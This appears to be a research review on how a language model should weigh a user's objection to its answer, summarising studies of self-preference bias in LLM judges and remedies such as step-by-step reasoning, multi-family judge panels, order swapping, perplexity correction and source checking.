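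Christensen treats sincerity as a separate question from knowledge and reasoning ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user is insincere and would dispute any answer, and that a sincere user is right 80% of the time. The objection is then evidence of about 2.9 to 1 against the model's answer, instead of 4 to 1, and the model's confidence should fall to 44%. The model should still switch, but the small chance of insincerity makes the decision much closer.

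The model usually knows very little about the user. Christensen discusses a stranger in a foil hat who claims that almost everyone else is deluded, and who therefore disputes nearly everything you could use to assess him. Christensen suggests that you should revise your belief to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person reliable, and that you don't have to revise it just because you can't prove you are the better judge. With an anonymous user, the model's best independent evidence may be how often users who dispute similar answers turn out to be right.

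Repeated disagreement can also be evidence about the user. In Christensen's example, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right 1% of the time. You are sure that yours is a good one, but a stranger's almanac contradicts one of its entries. If each entry is either true or false, your confidence in the disputed entry should fall from 98% to about 60%. If the stranger's almanac then contradicts yours on a second, unrelated entry, your confidence in the first should return to about 93%, because the stranger probably has one of the bad almanacs. A model could similarly come to distrust a user who disputed many unrelated facts, but it would need good grounds, apart from the disputed answers, for thinking that it was not the unreliable one.

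Familiarity with the user's wording can't replace any of this. The initial confidence already accounts for how improbable Saturn is as an answer, and a casual contraction is almost no evidence of whether the user knows astronomy. Wording can sometimes be a clue, as when someone misuses a technical term, but its value depends on how often people who write that way are right. Perplexity doesn't measure that, and someone who is guessing or lying can write a fluent, predictable message.

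## Ways to judge a disputed answer with less self-preference

A model that rechecks a disputed answer can miss the same mistake again. It can also favour an answer because it is in the model's own style, because the model knows it wrote it, or because it comes first. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these problems, but mostly with judges comparing finished answers and rarely with a model whose user had just objected.

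### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues tested judges on mathematics, general knowledge and code, and required them to answer with a single letter. In a further experiment, they asked the same models to reason step by step first. They also tested models of the same sizes that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model. The table shows how often each judge preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one on MATH500.

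| Judge | Letter only | Step-by-step reasoning | R1-trained model of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

Reasoning lowered the harmful rate of every judge, by two-thirds for Qwen2.5 7B but by only a fifth for Qwen2.5 32B. It helped less on MMLU, where the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48.1% to 41.2%. That makes sense, because reasoning lets a judge redo a calculation but not work out a fact it never learned.

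The last column is harder to interpret. The R1-trained models judged their own answers, so they faced different mistakes from those in the other columns. Some of the averages also rest on very few questions. Qwen2.5 7B's rate against Gemma 2 2B fell from 80% to 20%, which could be a change on three questions out of five. Because a tie doesn't count as preferring one's own answer, a judge that declared more ties would also have a lower rate without accepting more corrections.

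Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control, which subtracts the credit a judge gives to other models' wrong answers. They found little evidence that reasoning reduces the surplus that remains. Its effect was inconsistent, and the surplus rose for Qwen models and on MMLU.

The two results are compatible because reasoning can make a judge better at spotting mistakes without making it any fairer to other authors. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong MMLU answers 62% and other models' wrong answers 43%. If reasoning lowered these figures to, say, 40% and 20%, the judge would back far fewer wrong answers, but it would favor its own by 20 points instead of 19.

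Results on IFEval fit this explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* varied how much two judges reasoned before deciding whether an answer had followed an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at high effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63 (interval 1.14 to 2.25). This can happen when a judge gets better at spotting failures in all answers but improves least on its own. For example, if a judge used to pass 20% of both its own and others' failed answers, and now passes 8% of its own and 5% of others', its ratio rises from 1 to 1.6. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with intervals too wide to show a trend.

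Reasoning is therefore worth its extra time and cost in a dispute, at least when the answer can be worked out. It makes the model less likely to accept a wrong answer, but there's no good evidence that it makes the model impartial.

### Choosing on one quality at a time

A judge that favors an answer's style may rate everything else about it too highly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to prevent this by having the judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn. The answer that wins on most of these criteria wins overall.

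To measure the effect, the researchers had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The researchers calculated the share of equally good pairs in which a judge chose its own answer in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, the share of equally good pairs from two other models in which the judge chose a given answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Eight models had a bias towards their own answers and nine had a bias against them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −22.9 points.

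The researchers then tried the remedy on four of the models that favoured themselves: LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Gemma 3. Their bias fell by 31.5% on average, and they stayed about as good at picking clearly better answers. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so bias in the other three must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes raised the bias slightly.

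These figures are somewhat uncertain. The two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, so many of the pairs treated as equal may not have been. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For example, it reports an overall bias of 12.4 points for a reasoning version of Qwen 3, but biases of at least 33 points on each of the three kinds of task that make up 86% of the prompts.

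The method also suits open-ended requests better than factual disputes. Only accuracy matters when the question is which planet has the most moons, but a majority vote over five qualities could pick a clear, well-organised answer that is wrong.

### Judges from several families

Models that didn't write the disputed answer should favour it less. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* replaced each judge with a majority vote of five models, one from each model family. The table gives the self-preference ratio for each model's answers when that model judged them alone and when the committee judged them.

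| Author of the answers | LiveCodeBench, judging alone | LiveCodeBench, committee | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On IFEval, the committee didn't change the ratio significantly for any author. On LiveCodeBench, it significantly lowered the ratio for every author except Qwen, but it still passed GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must also have passed each of these failures, probably because GPT-5's bugs are hard to spot. The remaining ratio is therefore mostly not due to GPT-5's self-preference, but a committee that misses the same errors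 as GPT-5 would still uphold its wrong answers.

The paper has direct evidence that judges share mistakes. In 1,850 LiveCodeBench verdicts on programs that had all failed the test, any "pass" was wrong, yet the five judges agreed more than chance would predict (alpha of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). On 60 such cases from IFEval, alpha was 0.308. Five judges therefore provide less information than five independent ones would, but still cost five times as much as one. Their disagreements are also useful, since self-preference on IFEval fell when the researchers dropped the criteria on which judges often disagreed.

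The paper attributes the benefit mainly to including accurate judges, but its analysis doesn't support this. Its regression over 2,497 possible committees predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the committee's verdicts. It also finds higher ratios among more accurate members, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

Chen and colleagues recommend sending each question to the model that performs best in its subject. In their experiments, models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. These correlations come partly from how accuracy was measured, because every comparison included the judge's own answer. A judge that always voted for itself would look more accurate the more questions it got right.

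A panel can also be biased if one of its members is related to the model whose answer is in dispute. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this with four families of open models, each judging every pair of families on 194 prompts. No judge saw its own text. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how much support a family's answers received from the judge in that family with how much they received from the other three judges.

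| Family of the answers | Support from the judge of that family | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four differences were significant. A more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, would have made Qwen look very biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Verdicts on which two human annotators agreed did not explain the family effect either.

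When a panel contained a judge related to one of the two candidates, its outcome differed from that of a balanced panel of four 18.5% of the time. Family preference doesn't explain all of these differences, since judges also differ in accuracy and position bias. The balanced panel is also an imperfect reference. It matched the human verdicts 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

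A dispute with a user is more lopsided than these comparisons. Judges from the model's family may be biased toward its initial answer, and no judges have a matching bias toward the user. It would be safer to leave out judges from the model's family.

### Showing the answers in both orders

Each judge in this study saw each pair in both orders, and in 55.4% of cases it named a different winner the second time. Random hesitation alone can't produce a rate that high. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently, the chance that its two verdicts conflict is

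$$2p(1-p)\le 0.5$$

The Gemma judge reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would reverse its verdict about as often.

Averaging the two orders cancels this bias but also discards information, because a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as a tie even if the judge had some preference. On pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the family effect was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 overall. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating 21.1 as the true figure, because those pairs come disproportionately from the steadier judges. For a single dispute, comparing the answers in both orders takes little extra effort, and conflicting verdicts are a sign that the model has no stable opinion.

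### Correcting for predictable text

Some remedies target low perplexity, and the same study suggests how much they might achieve. Over the first 400 characters, text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, against about 4 for other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, the family effect shrank by 61%.

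The researchers don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the bias, since training could produce both the predictability and the bias, as with GPT-4's disclaimers. They recommend recording the judge's probabilities as a warning sign.

Ohi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 overrate probable text. To reduce this bias, they put the cases where it was strongest in the judge's prompt as examples before it scored new texts. The bias fell, and the judge's scores agreed better with people's. This method needs cases that people have already scored on the same kind of task, which a model in conversation seldom has. The experiments also didn't test judges on their own answers.

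Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any that assign a text especially low perplexity. They haven't tested the idea, and it could reduce the influence of the best-informed judges. If the question is which planet has the most moons, a judge with accurate information will assign "Saturn" low perplexity because it is the right answer. Measuring perplexity only over the words that don't state the disputed claim would reduce this problem. Corrections of this kind can also overshoot, as Wang and colleagues' adjustment did with one search system.

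### Hiding who wrote each answer

If a judge favours text that it recognises as its own, disguising the text should reduce this bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this by replacing words with synonyms and by paraphrasing. Changing a few words reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers. The judge may therefore recognise, or simply agree with, something other than wording.

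It is uncertain how much self-preference there was to remove in such experiments. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same setup, which uses multiple-choice questions about long passages. Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 30.0%, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own 7.6 points less. Only Llama 4 Scout favored its own, by 6.5 points. If a disguise lowers a model's support for its own answer when the model didn't favor that answer to begin with, the disguise may just be making the text worse.

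Disguising the wording also doesn't remove explicit labels, which raised the ratings of identical text in experiments by Chae and colleagues. A prompt therefore has to drop phrases such as "your answer" and leave both answers unattributed. The same could be done in a debate between several models, where each sees the others' answers and may revise its own. Without names or turn markers, a model can still recognise an answer it agrees with, but the prompt doesn't show which one it gave.

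### Using these methods in a conversation

Four steps follow from these results. Only some of them have been tried in anything like a dispute.

| Step | What it should reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question afresh, with the initial answer out of view | The rise in confidence from seeing one's own answer | Tested in two-turn conversations |
| Restate both answers in one neutral style | Preference for familiar wording | Inferred from tests on judges |
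| Compare the answers side by side, in both orders | Pressure from the user's objection, and position bias | Side-by-side format tested against rebuttals; both orders tested only on judges |
| Check an outside source | Mistakes that the model would repeat | Tested with supplied documents, but not in a dispute |

**Answering afresh.** The model can answer the question again from a new prompt, which should leave out both its first answer and the user's objection. When Kumaran and colleagues hid only the first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer far too easily. The prompt also shouldn't hint at a dispute, because just inviting GPT-4o to change its answer may have lowered its confidence. The model can then weigh the user's objection separately, according to how reliable the user is likely to be. Nobody has tested this whole procedure.

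One way is to restate both answers in the same form, so that "Jupiter has the most" and "Saturn's got the most" become "Jupiter has the most known moons" and "Saturn has the most known moons." A fixed template or a different model should do the rewriting, since the model that gave the initial answer might improve its own side. Longer answers are riskier to rewrite because a summary may drop the step that contains the mistake, or turn "I think" into a flat assertion. If the user gave reasons, the restatement should keep them, because models respond to good reasons as well as to confident ones.

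**Comparing answers side by side** helped Kim and Khashabi's models more than a rebuttal did, but judges favour their own answers less when they check one answer at a time. Separate checks may therefore be better for claims with clear criteria, such as whether a program passes a test. If the model does compare answers, a preference that changes when the answers are reordered should count as no preference, and a stable one shouldn't count as new evidence in addition to the fresh answer.

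**Checking a source** is the only step that can correct a false belief the model learned in training, but models can trust documents too much, as GPT-4o did with the altered passages that Wu and colleagues gave it. The model should choose a source for its reliability before seeing which side it supports. It should also search for "number of known moons by planet" instead of "Jupiter most moons", which already contains an answer.

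Suppose the model answers the planets question afresh with 70% confidence in Jupiter, then finds a list that names Saturn. The list is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the model's. The odds on Jupiter fall from 2.33 to 0.12, a probability of about 11%. If the model had kept its initial answer in view and started at an inflated 90%, the list would still have lowered its confidence to 32%, and it would have switched. A good source can therefore make up for a biased starting point, so the other steps matter most for questions that no source settles.
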